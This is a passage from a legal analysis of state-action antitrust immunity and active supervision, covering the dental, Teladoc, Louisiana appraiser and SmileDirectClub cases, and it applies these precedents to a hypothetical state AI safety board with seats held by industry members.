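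The director of a nonprofit evaluator meets the FTC staff's definition of an active market participant if the board can accredit evaluators or write the tests they must run, because the director then provides a service that the board has authority to regulate. The nonprofit could profit from a rule that disqualified a cheaper competitor. The independent verification organizations that SB 813 proposed would be in the same position with any board that designated them. Nonprofit status should make little difference, since trade associations are usually nonprofits too, and Kennedy used them as his example of bodies that need supervision.

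An executive whose company buys AI services has the best claim not to count as a market participant. Allensworth excluded purchasers from that category because they want low prices and good quality, which tends to offset the risk that sellers will favor themselves. A hospital executive who wants cheap and reliable models, for example, would normally have good reason to oppose a rule that kept out a new supplier. The Supreme Court has called purchasers "market participants" in cases about states that favor their own citizens in trade, but the phrase has a different purpose there.

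The argument for counting a customer as a market participant is stronger when it also resells a developer's model inside its own product, trains models itself, or has an exclusive contract that would lose its value if a new developer entered the market. An executive of a company that resells models to the public should count if the board regulates such sales, but an ordinary customer should not.

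### Stakes and opinions

The last candidate is an advocate at a nonprofit whose donors own shares in AI companies. If a board decision made those companies more valuable, the donors would be richer, but the advocate would benefit only if they then gave more to the nonprofit. A nonprofit that depends on one such donor may well avoid positions that would cost the donor money. But the connection is weaker than the professor's because the money does not come from a developer. The advocate is not a market participant under existing authority. A foundation that owned a large block of a developer's shares would be more like an investor, so one of its employees might count as a participant.

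Whether a board member counts as a market participant for immunity depends on the member's financial stake, not on whether the member agrees with the industry. Calling someone an "ally" of the industry can mean either. An advocate might argue for years that only large, careful companies should train powerful models, and frontier developers might welcome the argument, but that doesn't make the advocate a participant if they have no financial stake in the industry. A developer's engineer is a participant even if they criticize the company in public and vote against it at every meeting.

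This result follows from the structural risk that Kennedy described, because the advocate has opinions but no private interest to confuse with the state's goals, even though the engineer is plainly the more independent of the two. A court that counted opinions would have to question members about their beliefs, and the Court in *Omni* told judges not to make a similar inquiry. It would also have trouble finding anyone who knew much about AI and had no view on how to regulate it. The supervision rule does not require a governor to avoid filling a board with people who agree with the largest developers, though the governor may have good political reasons to avoid it.

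### Members from rival companies

Before counting votes, a court has to decide whether to count market participants with different interests as one group. An AI board might seat employees of competing companies, along with an employee of a cloud company that rents computers to all of them.

Allensworth considered the same problem on boards that license several occupations. Georgia has one board for counselors, social workers and marriage therapists. Their services overlap, so a barrier against new marriage therapists also sends clients to the other two groups. The shared interest is less obvious on Colorado's board for architects, engineers and land surveyors. These professions work on the same buildings, and if the architect charges more, the client has less to spend on the surveyor, so one might expect surveyors to vote against restrictions that protect architects.

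Allensworth would count them all anyway. Board members vote on many restrictions over the years and can talk to each other between votes. All the groups can charge more if they support each other's restrictions, but none gets much if each opposes the others'. A few large companies that dominate a market face the same choice when they decide whether to undercut each other, and they sometimes learn to cooperate without an explicit agreement.

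The argument applies well to frontier developers. A developer that publishes its models and one that keeps them secret might disagree about a publication rule, but both could gain from a licensing process too expensive for a new company. Kennedy treated North Carolina's dentists as a single group without asking how often they disagreed, and a court would probably treat developers' employees the same way. The cloud company's employee should count as part of the group only if the board also regulates cloud services.

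### Counting votes on a nine-seat board

Suppose a state creates a nine-member AI safety board and gives four seats to employees of frontier developers. The other five go to people with no stake in the industry. The board acts by majority vote and needs at least five members present to do business.

When all nine members vote, a measure needs five votes, so the five outsiders can pass one without the four industry members, who cannot pass one by themselves. If "controlling number" means a majority of the seats, the board doesn't need supervision.

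Whether a bloc of members controls a board can depend on attendance and voting rules. If *n* members vote and a measure needs *t* votes, a bloc of at least *t* members can pass it alone. A bloc of more than *n* − *t* members can block it, because fewer than *t* votes remain to support it.

| Who votes, and under what rule | Votes needed | Smallest bloc that can pass a measure alone | Smallest bloc that can block one |
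|---|---|---|---|
| All nine, simple majority | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Seven, simple majority | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Five (a bare quorum), simple majority | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All nine, two-thirds | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| All nine, seven votes required | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| A three-member committee, simple majority | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If two outsiders miss a meeting, the four industry members are a majority of the seven present. At a bare quorum, three industry members are a majority. Harris and Lee reported that the more cautious observers read "controlling number" as a majority of a quorum until courts rule otherwise. Under that reading, this board could seat only two industry members without supervision.

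Allensworth's test is whether the market participants, voting together, can determine the outcome without anyone else's agreement. Allensworth applied it to each decision, so the invented board might need supervision for a rule it adopted in March with two outsiders missing, but not for a rule adopted in April with everyone present. The state might reply that Kennedy examined a board's structure in advance, and that one member's absence is not part of the structure. The reply has some force, but a quorum rule that lets industry members decide alone is part of the structure. Harris and Lee's cautious reading applies to the quorum rule before anyone misses a meeting, so it is easier for a state to plan around.

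Missing outsiders are a common problem. Allensworth also read hundreds of minutes from more than eighty boards and found that lay members' seats were disproportionately the empty ones. Three of these boards had the same proportions as the invented AI board, with four practitioners among nine seats:

- In Florida, three seats for outsiders on the midwifery council were empty between 2012 and 2014, so midwives could decide matters at most of its meetings.
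- In Massachusetts, physician assistants were the majority at most of their board's meetings from 2014 onward because other members did not attend.
- In Maine, the board for radiologic technology had five empty seats, and three of the four remaining members held licenses.

New Jersey's court reporting board had six seats, but at several meetings the only people present were two court reporters, who made decisions for the whole board.

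A vacancy does more harm than an absence because it can last for years. It can also lower the quorum if the statute counts only filled seats. If two outsiders' seats on the hypothetical board were empty, seven members would remain and the quorum would be four, so the industry members could meet without anyone else. These seats might be especially hard to fill on an AI board, since many people who understand frontier models work for a developer or own shares in one.

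### When a veto amounts to control

A legislature might require six votes out of nine because it wants broad agreement. On the invented board, that rule would give the four industry members a veto, since the five outsiders could no longer pass anything alone. If the rule requires six votes regardless of attendance, absences reduce the number of members needed to block a measure. When only seven members attend, any two of them can do so.

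The FTC's staff treat a veto as control, and Allensworth advised states to avoid supermajority rules because such rules complicate the analysis and tend to increase practitioners' influence. Whether a veto harms competition depends on what happens when the board does nothing. If companies may sell models unless the board forbids it, an industry veto prevents restrictions and leaves the market open, which could be very bad for safety but seems unlikely to exclude a competitor. If nobody may sell a model without the board's approval, the same veto lets four employees of established developers keep a new developer out.

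Industry members can also use a veto to bargain. They could refuse to support a testing rule unless it exempted models already on sale, and the outsiders might accept the exemption rather than have no rule. The industry members would then have decided the exemption's terms even though the outsiders voted for it. This is a good reason to follow the staff's view even when the board has no licensing power.

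*Parker* would be weak support for a state defending a board whose decisions nobody else reviews. The raisin growers in that case had a veto too, but a state commission had reviewed their program first.

### Industry drafts and habitual deference

Boards often give technical work to a committee, and on an AI safety board the members best able to write a testing standard may be employees of AI developers. The legal effect depends on whether the committee decides on the standard or only drafts it.

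If the board lets a committee make final decisions, a court should count the committee's members. The Texas Board of Nursing let a committee of two nurses and one lay member make final decisions on admission and discipline. Nurses did not dominate the full board, but Allensworth would still require supervision of the committee's decisions. Kennedy's holding supports this approach because it refers to "decisionmakers" rather than board members.

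If three industry members write a draft and all nine members vote on it, the outsiders have five votes, enough to reject it. But they might approve every draft unchanged, because none of them can tell whether a test is sound or where its passing mark should be. The FTC's staff would then say that the industry members control the board in fact, as in the staff's example of three board members who generally defer to two dentists.

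Allensworth accepted that members of a mixed board tend to defer to whoever seems to know most, but would still judge control only by votes and the procedural rules that affect them. If immunity depended on how persuasive some members were, a state could never be sure that changing a board's membership had secured it. Allensworth found a parallel in *Board of Estimate of New York City v. Morris* (1989), in which the Supreme Court judged equal representation by population and declined to ask how much power each district had in practice. In corporate law, by contrast, a Delaware court found that a minority shareholder controlled a company, partly because the shareholder's representatives had a long history of getting their way despite holding only five of eleven board seats.

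A court is more likely to adopt Allensworth's reading than the staff's. The phrase "controlling number" suggests something a judge can count, and a judge who had to measure influence would soon be asking about motives, which courts may not examine under *Omni*. But Kennedy avoided the word "majority," so the staff's reading remains possible, and the FTC can act on it. Outsiders may also be more likely to defer to industry members on an AI board than on a dental board. A lay member can ask a second dentist whether a treatment is dangerous, but the outsiders on an AI board might have nobody to ask about an unreleased model except the company that built it. If the minutes showed that they had approved forty industry drafts unchanged, the state would have trouble persuading a judge that the outsiders had decided anything.

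## Active supervision and the Texas telemedicine case

Whether a board like North Carolina's can keep its immunity depends on the four constant requirements of active supervision that the U.S. Supreme Court listed in 2015:

1. The supervisor must review the substance of the anticompetitive decision, not only the procedure that produced it.
2. The supervisor must have the power to veto or modify particular decisions so that they accord with state policy.
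3. The supervisor must actually make a decision. The mere possibility of review is not enough.
4. The supervisor must not be an active market participant.

Their aim is "realistic assurance" that a restraint promotes state policy and not merely the private interests of the people who imposed it.

Later in 2015 a federal judge in Texas applied the list to a medical board that had restricted doctors' ability to prescribe by telephone. The Texas board had adopted a formal rule, which the state's courts and legislature could examine, while North Carolina's dental board had relied on letters. An AI board would probably also act through formal rules, so the Texas case is the closer model.

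### A surgeon in Astoria and the title insurers

The requirements that a supervisor review the substance of a decision and have the power to veto it come from a lawsuit between doctors in Astoria, Oregon, a city of about 10,000 people with one hospital. Most of the hospital's medical staff worked for a private practice called the Astoria Clinic. Timothy Patrick, a surgeon at the clinic, turned down a partnership in 1973 and set up a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then sent surgical patients as far as 50 miles away rather than refer them to Patrick. They often refused to provide backup for his patients, and criticized him for not having enough backup. In 1981 a hospital committee voted to end his right to practice at the hospital. He resigned before a second committee, chaired by a clinic partner, could rule on the charges. He also sued, and a jury awarded him $650,000, which the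 trial court tripled.

A federal appeals court found substantial evidence that the clinic's doctors had acted in bad faith, but it held them immune because Oregon supervised this kind of peer review. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), with no justice dissenting. State officials must "have and exercise power" to review particular anticompetitive acts and to disapprove those that do not accord with state policy. The clinic's doctors pointed to three possible supervisors, and none of them had that power:

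- Oregon's Health Division could punish a hospital that had no peer-review procedure, but it could not overturn what a committee decided.
- Hospitals had to notify the state Board of Medical Examiners when they ended a doctor's privileges, but nothing in Oregon law let the board reverse them.
- The state's courts had never clearly said that they would review such decisions. If they did, they would ask only whether the procedure was reasonable and whether some evidence showed a threat to patients.

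The justices did not decide whether review by a court could ever count as active supervision. Texas later tried to use that opening.

The Astoria case also shows why a supervisor should be disinterested, although the Court did not rely on this point in its 1988 decision. When the Board of Medical Examiners investigated Patrick in 1979, a clinic partner chaired the investigating committee and drafted the letter of reprimand. The board withdrew the letter after Patrick went to court. If Oregon had given that board a veto over hospital decisions, Patrick's competitors might have supervised themselves.

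The requirement that review actually happen is explained most fully in a case about title insurance, which protects property buyers against defects in the seller's ownership. The FTC accused six of the largest title insurers of fixing their fees for searching public records. The insurers set uniform fees through private "rating bureaus" licensed by the states. A bureau filed its rates with the state insurance office, and the rates took effect unless the office rejected them within a set period. A federal appeals court considered this enough supervision because each state had a program with staff, money and legal authority.

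In *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that when private parties set rates and the state has only an optional veto, the companies must show that officials took the steps needed to determine the specifics of the rate-setting. Officials in Wisconsin and Montana had checked most filings for arithmetic and some not at all. In Montana, one rate took effect although the rating bureau had not supplied information the state requested. In Wisconsin, a rate was in force for seven years before the bureau provided additional information.

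In *Ticor*, Wisconsin, Montana and 34 other states supported the FTC, while California and three others opposed it. The 36 states argued that broad immunity would make it harder for them to regulate, since any new program might shield private price-fixing that they had never meant to approve. The Court agreed, and held that a state should be responsible only for restraints it has sanctioned and undertaken to control. This weakens the objection that the supervision requirement is simply an intrusion on the states, because most states had asked the Court for something very like it.

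### What the FTC's staff look for

The FTC staff's 2015 guidance also gave three factors for adequate supervision, which Epstein Becker Green's *FTC Issues State Action Guidance for State Regulatory Boards* and Manatt's *FTC Issues Guidance on Active Supervision of State Regulatory Boards* both describe. The supervisor should gather the information needed to judge the board's proposal, for instance by collecting data, holding hearings or inviting public comments. It should then evaluate the proposal on its merits and explain its decision in writing.

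Kennedy's list does not mention a written decision. But a state that claims its supervisor made an independent decision has to prove it, and a signed explanation written at the time is much better evidence than the official's memory several years later. Written reasons also help voters hold the official accountable.

Supervision has to concern the restraint on competition. Venable's *Antitrust Immunity for State Licensing Boards* pointed out that reviewing a board's hiring, contracts and finances does not count. Epstein Becker Green noted that following the staff's factors is neither necessary nor sufficient for a state to keep its immunity.

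### The face-to-face rule

Teladoc sells medical consultations by telephone. Employers pay a subscription for their workers, who can ask for a doctor at any hour. A doctor licensed in Texas reads the patient's records, calls the patient and may prescribe certain drugs, but not controlled substances. Teladoc says a consultation costs a fraction of the price of an office visit.

Since 2003 the Texas Medical Board had required doctors to establish a diagnosis before prescribing dangerous drugs, through acceptable practices "such as" taking a history and performing a physical examination. In June 2011 the board wrote to Teladoc that the rule required a face-to-face examination. Teladoc alleged that Texas doctors had complained to the board about the competition. A state court blocked the board's interpretation, and in December 2014 an appeals court held that the board had in effect replaced "such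 as" with "including", which amounted to making a new rule without following the required procedure.

The board issued an emergency rule the next month, and Teladoc persuaded a state court to block that too. On April 10, 2015, the board adopted a similar rule through formal rulemaking. The rule required doctors to see patients in person before prescribing, even when this was not medically necessary. The board had 19 members, most of them practicing doctors by Teladoc's account. The *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission*, filed on appeal in 2016, recounts Teladoc's allegation that 12 of the 14 members who voted for the rule were practicing doctors.

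Teladoc and two of its doctors sued the board's members under the Sherman Act on April 29, 2015, challenging the 2015 rule and a 2010 rule that restricted video consultations. After hearing evidence that patients would face higher prices and have less access to care, the trial court temporarily barred the board from enforcing the 2015 rule. The board first raised immunity after that ruling, in a motion to dismiss, which Judge Robert Pitman denied on December 14, 2015 (*Teladoc, Inc. et al v. Texas Medical Board, et al*, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas).

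### Why Texas's oversight was not supervision

Pitman first decided that the board had to prove it was immune. The board had argued that immunity concerned the court's power to hear the case, which would have required Teladoc to show that the board was not immune, but Pitman treated immunity as a defense. Both sides accepted that the board needed active supervision for immunity, so they disputed only whether any of the state's existing forms of oversight qualified.

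The board relied mostly on the courts. Texas law lets a person harmed by an agency's rule ask a judge to declare the rule invalid. The board argued that state statutes embody state policy, so a judge who checks a rule against the statute also checks it against state policy. But Texas judges decide only whether the agency exceeded the authority the legislature gave it, not whether its policy is wise. A law that lets doctors regulate prescriptions allows many possible rules, some of which restrict competition far more than others, and a judge might have to uphold almost any of them. The board could not cite a case in which a court had rejected a rule because it conflicted with state policy.

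Pitman added that a judge could invalidate a rule but not modify it. This point is weaker, because Kennedy required the power to veto *or* modify, and striking down a rule looks much like a veto. The more serious problem is that the judge may strike down a rule only for being unlawful, whereas a supervisor must be able to reject a lawful rule for being bad policy.

In a footnote, the board also cited the requirement that an agency publish a "reasoned justification" for each rule. Pitman thought this requirement was procedural, and by the board's own description it required little more than a lawyer's certification that the rule was within the agency's authority.

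Doctors could also appeal to a court when the board disciplined them or ordered them to stop doing something. In these appeals, a Texas judge reviews the evidence and can reverse a decision that is arbitrary or lacks substantial support, but must defer to the agency's judgment rather than substitute the court's own. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas cited a 1989 Ninth Circuit ruling about a hospital. State judges in that case could ask whether the hospital's decision was rational, lawful, fair and consistent with public policy. The Ninth Circuit held that even that review was not active supervision, because a judge who disagreed with the hospital still had to accept its decision.

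The board also argued that the legislature oversaw it through two procedures. One was sunset review, in which lawmakers periodically decide whether an agency should continue to exist. The medical board's last review was in 2005, before it adopted either disputed rule, and the next was due in 2017. The board admitted that the commission that ran these reviews could not veto or modify a rule. The other procedure sent every proposed rule to a legislative committee, which could tell the agency that it supported or opposed the proposal. The agency was free to ignore the committee, and Teladoc alleged that no committee had commented on either rule.

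Finally, the board argued that a state only needs a system that gives realistic assurance of good behavior, and that these procedures together provided it. In response, Pitman cited *Patrick*, in which the Supreme Court had held that some state involvement or monitoring is not enough, and that the state must review the particular restraint and be able to disapprove it.

Teladoc had also brought a constitutional claim that the rules discriminated against doctors outside Texas, which required it to show that the board acted for the state. The board objected that Teladoc could not treat it as the state for this claim but not for the antitrust claim. Pitman saw no contradiction, because a board can act for the state and still lack the supervision it needs for antitrust immunity. An AI board without that supervision could likewise be bound by the Constitution and still be subject to the Sherman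 Act, as a private body would be.

### What the ruling settled

On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they support a plausible claim. Pitman held that the board had not shown enough supervision to end the case at that stage. The board could have tried again later, for example with evidence that a state official had studied the rule and approved it. Pitman did not find that competing doctors had prompted the board's campaign or that the face-to-face rule violated the Sherman Act, and he did not reach the question of clear articulation. A trial judge's ruling also does not bind other judges.

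His reasoning on supervision is still more durable than the early stage of the case suggests, because statutes and earlier decisions determine what a Texas judge or a legislative committee may do to a rule, and a trial would not have changed them. Many states have similar laws on judicial review, so their boards would face much the same argument.

### The appeal

A party in federal court normally cannot appeal until there is a final judgment. The board appealed in January 2016 anyway, relying on an exception for a few rulings that are separate from the merits of the case and too important to wait. The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, had applied that exception to local public bodies in 1996.

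Mintz's *Texas Medical Board Seeks State Action Immunity Protection in Fifth Circuit Brief* summarized the board's main argument, that active supervision is "flexible and context-dependent". On this view, a board needs less supervision if it is less likely to misbehave. The board said it was unlikely to pursue private interests because the governor appointed its members and could remove them, and because its doctors came from many kinds of practice. It also cited its members' oaths, the state's ethics and open-government laws, and its duty to report to the legislature. The American Medical Association and Texas Medical Association filed a brief supporting the board, as did the Federation of State Medical Boards.

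The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission supported Teladoc. They first argued that the appeal was premature. A president or a state may have a right not to stand trial, they reasoned, and an appeal after trial comes too late to protect that right. But *Parker* only interpreted what the Sherman Act prohibits, so a board wrongly denied immunity can have the judgment reversed after trial. Two other federal appeals courts had already adopted this position. If it is correct, a state board may have to go through years of litigation before an appeals court considers whether it was immune.

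The agencies argued that a state has flexibility in how it supervises a board only after it has met all four constant requirements. Being appointed by the governor did not remove the doctors' economic interests, and specialists who did not compete directly with Teladoc might still want to protect office-based medicine. There was no evidence that any disinterested official had ever reviewed the substance of the rules.

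Unlike Pitman, the agencies also pointed out that a court reviews a rule only if somebody sues. A lawsuit is expensive for the person who brings it, while the benefits of winning may be spread over thousands of patients, so quite possibly nobody will sue. The rule then takes effect without any decision by the state, much as the title insurers' rates did.

The American Antitrust Institute, a group that files briefs in competition cases, also wanted the court to dismiss the appeal, but it was more open to treating judicial review as active supervision. It thought a court's review could in theory qualify if it was rigorous enough and a challenger could readily obtain it before the rule took effect. Texas law might meet that standard, but this was unclear, and the board had the burden of proof.

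The federal agencies attacked this theory because it would make immunity depend on who was suing. The institute itself said that this kind of review would not be enough in a case brought by consumers or the government. A rule could therefore be immune when Teladoc challenged it but not when the FTC did. That would be strange, since the plaintiff's identity has no bearing on whether the state adopted the restraint.

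Fifty-five antitrust and competition scholars took a stricter view than the institute. According to the summary of their argument reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *What do you get when doctors regulate doctors?*, a court's review would count as active supervision only if the judge decided the merits of the particular decision afresh, without deferring to the board. The review would also have to come before anyone was harmed, and without forcing victims into costly litigation. Ordinary courts wait for someone to sue, so it is hard to see how they could meet the last condition.

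The scholars also rejected what they called the board's "sliding scale", under which good safeguards would reduce the need for supervision. They praised ethics rules and similar safeguards but observed that none of these ensures that a disinterested official approves of a specific decision. They added that courts could not administer such a scale, which seems right. A court can find the facts needed to apply Kennedy's four requirements, but under a sliding scale a judge would have to estimate how far an oath or an open-meetings law had reduced the temptation to exclude a competitor, then decide how much supervision the remaining temptation required.

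### How the case ended

The Fifth Circuit never decided the appeal. In October 2016, five weeks after the federal agencies filed their brief, it granted the board's request to drop the case there, King & Spalding reported. The lawsuit then paused while the Texas legislature considered telemedicine. Haynes Boone's *The Tide in Texas Is Turning Toward Telemedicine* explained that the board's rules could not override a new statute.

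The governor signed that statute, Senate Bill 1107, on May 27, 2017. It essentially eliminated the disputed rules, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Texas Legislature Expands Telemedicine*. Teladoc dropped its suit at the end of November, as Perlman reported in *Teladoc Drops Antitrust Suit Against Texas Med Board* (2017), and no court decided whether the board had broken antitrust law.

Elected officials had finally decided whether Texans could get prescriptions by telephone. They could instead have required face-to-face visits by statute, and that requirement would not have needed active supervision.

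### The same test for an AI board

A statute creating an AI safety board would probably include some of the safeguards Texas relied on. Suppose employees of frontier developers control such a board, and it bars companies from selling an advanced model in the state until the model passes a $10 million test. A startup that cannot afford the test sues, and the state claims immunity. No AI case settles this question, so the answers here are inferences from the cases about doctors, dentists and insurers.

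| Safeguard | Who decides | Does it examine the merits of the testing rule? | Can it stop the rule? | Does it happen for every rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial review | A judge | Usually only legality and evidence | Only if the rule is unlawful | No, someone must sue |
| Annual report to the legislature | Nobody has to | Not necessarily | No | Yes, but often after the rule takes effect |
| Sunset review | The legislature | No, it considers the whole agency | Only by ending or changing the agency | No, years may pass between reviews |
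| Notice and comment | The board itself | Yes | Only if the board changes its mind | Usually |

Judicial review is the strongest of the four, but it would probably still fail as active supervision. A court would ask whether the statute allows the board to require tests and whether some evidence supports this one, which the board's engineers could easily supply. The judge might then uphold the rule without considering whether a test costing $500,000 would catch the same dangerous models, a question a supervisor should ask. Judges may also be particularly reluctant to second-guess a technical board about how to test a frontier model.

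A legislature could improve on this by letting a court consider each rule afresh before it takes effect. The American Antitrust Institute's argument would then help the state, and *Patrick* leaves the possibility open. But the federal agencies' objection would remain if the court had to wait for a lawsuit. A startup that cannot afford a $10 million test may not want to pay for a lawsuit either, and could sell its model in other states instead. If every rule went to the court automatically, the objection would be much weaker, but the court would be doing the job of a regulatory agency.

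Annual reports do much less to establish active supervision. North Carolina's dental board had to file them and still lost its claim to antitrust immunity. Oregon's hospitals had to notify the state when they ended a doctor's privileges, but the Supreme Court gave the notice no weight because the body that received it could not reverse the decision. Even if an AI board's report is thorough and public, legislators do not approve the testing rule by reading it.

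The state could let the legislature cancel any rule within, say, 60 days of receiving it. But if the legislature did nothing in that time, the state would have the same problem as Wisconsin and Montana in *Ticor*. It would need to show that somebody had considered the test and decided to keep it. If the legislature instead passed a law adopting the test, no supervision would be necessary.

Sunset review is even less suited to AI than to medicine. Texas's medical board went twelve years between reviews. Frontier developers release new models several times a year, so a testing rule could determine which companies compete for many generations of models before lawmakers reviewed the board again. They would then vote on whether the state needs an AI board, and many might sensibly vote yes without knowing anything about the rule.

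Notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and invites the public to respond, does address the rule's substance. The startup could explain that the test is too expensive and propose a cheaper one, and independent researchers could say whether the cheaper one works. But the board would decide how to respond to these comments, so the developers' employees would be judging objections to their own rule. The comments would be far more useful to an outside supervisor, who could rely on them when reviewing the rule, as the FTC's staff suggested.

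A state might go further and require a separate commission to approve each rule before it takes effect. Every rule would then be reviewed, but not necessarily on its merits. North Carolina's Rules Review Commission checks whether a rule is clear, within the agency's authority and reasonably necessary to carry out a statute. This review appeared to be enough, according to NCBarBlog's *Recent Guidance On the ‘State Supervision’ Requirement*, but the FTC had ruled in April 2018 that a similar framework elsewhere was inadequate.

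The state's last resort would be to argue, as the Texas board did, that the safeguards together amount to active supervision. They would make the board more careful and easier to monitor, but the state could not identify a disinterested official who had reviewed the $10 million test and decided that it accorded with state policy.

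## Later rulings on appraisers, dentists, doctors and taxi operators

In July 2017, six weeks after the FTC filed a complaint against Louisiana's board of property appraisers, the governor ordered state officials to start reviewing the board's decisions. In that case and several others since 2015, courts and the FTC have considered how much a supervisor has to do and whether a board that is denied immunity can appeal before trial. None of the cases involved AI, so any implications for an AI board are inferences.

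### Louisiana's late supervision

Mortgage lenders often hire appraisal management companies to find someone to value a house. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required lenders to pay appraisers a "customary and reasonable" rate for the local market. In 2013, the Louisiana Real Estate Appraisers Board adopted a rule on how management companies had to comply. The FTC's *Analysis of Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* describes allegations that the board commissioned and published surveys of appraisal fees, investigated companies that paid less than the median fees in the surveys, and required them in settlements to pay at least the median. About half the fees in any survey are below the median, so the board was treating many ordinary prices as violations.

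Seven of the board's ten members were certified appraisers, according to the National Association of Realtors. Two came from the state bankers' association, and one represented a management company. The governor appointed all ten.

The Louisiana Real Estate Appraisers Board told the FTC that the governor's order of July 11, 2017 let the state's Commissioner of Administration approve, reject or modify the board's rules. The order also had the Division of Administrative Law review how the board enforced them. The board then repealed its fee rule, closed its pending investigations and canceled the one decision it had made under the old rule. It published a new version, took comments, and sent the rule and the record to the commissioner, the governor and the legislature. None of them objected, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. The board asked the FTC to drop the complaint,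 saying the problem no longer existed.

The FTC rejected the board's claim of immunity on April 10, 2018. It looked for an adequate factual record, a written decision on the merits, and a specific assessment of whether the rule met the standards the legislature had set. These requirements resemble those in the 2015 staff guidance, but the FTC had now applied them in a ruling. The commissioner had held no hearings and approved the rule in one sentence saying it furthered the state's goals. The legislature had held no hearings either, and the rule took effect because nobody stopped it.

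The review of enforcement was also inadequate. The Division of Administrative Law had 30 days to review each complaint or settlement. But when the board imposed a remedy after an investigation, the division could ask only whether the board had acted arbitrarily or capriciously. The FTC concluded that this left important parts of the board's work unsupervised.

According to the Realtors, the FTC rejected the governor's fix because the review was thin, not simply because it came late. A state that notices the problem only after a lawsuit may therefore still be able to protect its future rules, though it can't easily protect the old ones. The FTC also found that nobody had supervised the 2013 rule, which had taken effect automatically 45 days after the board submitted it to the legislature.

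A state could easily repeat Louisiana's mistake with an AI board. Suppose the board sends a long technical standard for testing models to a department head who has no technical staff. The department head might have full power to reject the standard but no way to judge whether a cheaper test would work. The department head would then likely approve it in one line, and the FTC would probably treat that as no supervision.

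### Who controlled the board, and what federal law required

The Louisiana board also argued that it didn't need supervision, because most of its members did not participate in the market for residential appraisals. Its rule concerned fees for appraising homes, but at least four of its appraisers had to hold a "general" license, and the board's lawyer told the FTC that bankers and commercial appraisers made up a majority. On this view, the FTC would have to examine each member's business to decide who participated in the residential market.

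The FTC instead adopted a fixed rule that anyone licensed by the board is an active market participant, as its staff had advised in 2015 about orthodontists. For an AI board, the nearest equivalent of a licensee is probably an employee of any company the board can regulate. An engineer whose employer sells coding tools would then count as a participant even if a rule covered only medical models.

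The board also argued in its defense that it was only carrying out federal law. The FTC answered that this defense works only when a board can't obey both the federal rule and the antitrust laws. Congress had asked for reasonable fees but had not told Louisiana's appraisers to set a floor at the median. Congress had also invited states to help regulate appraisals, and a state could do so through a board it properly supervised.

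States may well want to use the same defense for AI. If Congress passed a law asking states to ensure that developers test frontier models, a board controlled by developers might claim that it was only following that law. Under the FTC's reasoning, the claim would fail unless federal law required the particular test that kept competitors out.

The board settled in 2021, shortly before its trial at the FTC was due to begin, and admitted no violation. The FTC announced the final agreement on April 5, 2022, according to its case page, *In the Matter of Louisiana Real Estate Appraisers Board*. The board had to rescind its fee rule and may not set appraisal fees. For 20 years, it must tell the FTC whenever it adopts a rule about those fees. No court reviewed the FTC's ruling on supervision, which the FTC made in a case it had brought itself. A judge might find the ruling persuasive but would not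 have to follow it.

### A governor's signature in Georgia

A Georgia statute already gave the governor the "authority and duty to actively supervise" professional boards, with power to approve, remand, modify or reverse their rules. A dispute about teeth straightening then raised the question whether the governor had actually used that power.

SmileDirectClub sold clear aligners at a steep discount. Its technicians scanned customers' teeth in shops, a dentist licensed in Georgia reviewed the results from elsewhere, and the aligners came in the mail. In January 2018 the Georgia Board of Dentistry voted to require a dentist in the building during such scans. Nine of its eleven members were practicing dentists. Governor Nathan Deal approved the change in April in a document called a "Certification of Active Supervision," which based his approval on the board's authority under Georgia law to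 make rules about dental assistants.

SmileDirectClub sued the board members, who claimed immunity. A panel of the Eleventh Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled against them in August 2020. In *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle* (2020), Judge Anderson accepted that the governor had all the power a supervisor needs, but saw no sign in the certification that the governor had considered whether the rule was a good idea. The governor appeared to have checked only whether the board was allowed to make it, roughly the same check a Texas court would have made in Teladoc's case.

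The members also argued that the rule was the governor's own act, so it needed no supervision and was automatically immune, like an act of the legislature. Anderson assumed for the sake of argument that a governor could count as sovereign, a question the Supreme Court has left open. He still rejected the argument after comparing the case with the one about the Arizona bar examination, in which Arizona's supreme court had itself approved the grading formula and considered Edward Ronwin's petition against it. Anderson reasoned that it would make no sense if a governor who had done too little to count as a supervisor had done enough to make the rule his own.

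This is a serious problem for AI boards that answer to a governor. A governor who studied a testing rule, changed it and issued it in an executive order would have a better claim than Deal to have made the decision, though the Supreme Court might still hold that a governor isn't sovereign. A governor's signature on a board's draft adds little without evidence of what happened before the signing.

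Evidence that Deal considered the rule's substance may exist even if the certificate doesn't mention it. The panel was ruling only on a motion to dismiss, and it noted that the board members might later find such evidence. The trial judge had wanted to know whether the board gave Deal all the relevant information, whether anyone meaningfully reviewed it, or whether the governor's office had "rubberstamped" the rule.

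The case ended without an answer. In July 2022 the judge dismissed the suit "for now" because SmileDirectClub's core business conflicted with other parts of Georgia law regardless of what happened to the rule, according to Law360's *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle et al*. The company went bankrupt and dropped the case in December 2023.

The panel's opinion is also not binding, because the full court vacated it in December 2020 when it voted to rehear the case, *SmileDirectClub, LLC v. Battle*. The full court's 2021 ruling decided only whether the members could appeal and did not discuss the governor. Still, the panel's reasoning follows closely from the 1992 title insurance case, and the FTC had reached much the same conclusion about Louisiana, so a state would be unwise to rely on a signature alone.

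### How the Texas Medical Board won

The Texas Medical Board, which had failed to show active supervision when Teladoc sued it, won an antitrust case in the same federal court less than two years later. The plaintiff was George Allibone, a doctor who offered complementary and alternative medicine. The board had begun disciplinary proceedings against him after former patients and a former employee complained. Allibone alleged that the complaints were a pretext for protecting conventional doctors, and that the board had chosen conventional doctors to review the complaints.

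Judge Sam Sparks dismissed the antitrust claims on October 20, 2017, as A&O Shearman's *United States District Court For The Western District Of Texas Grants Motion* (2017) reported. Most failed because of sovereign immunity, a separate protection that generally prevents private parties from suing a state in federal court without its consent. This immunity covered both the board and its members, because Allibone had sued the members in their official capacities.

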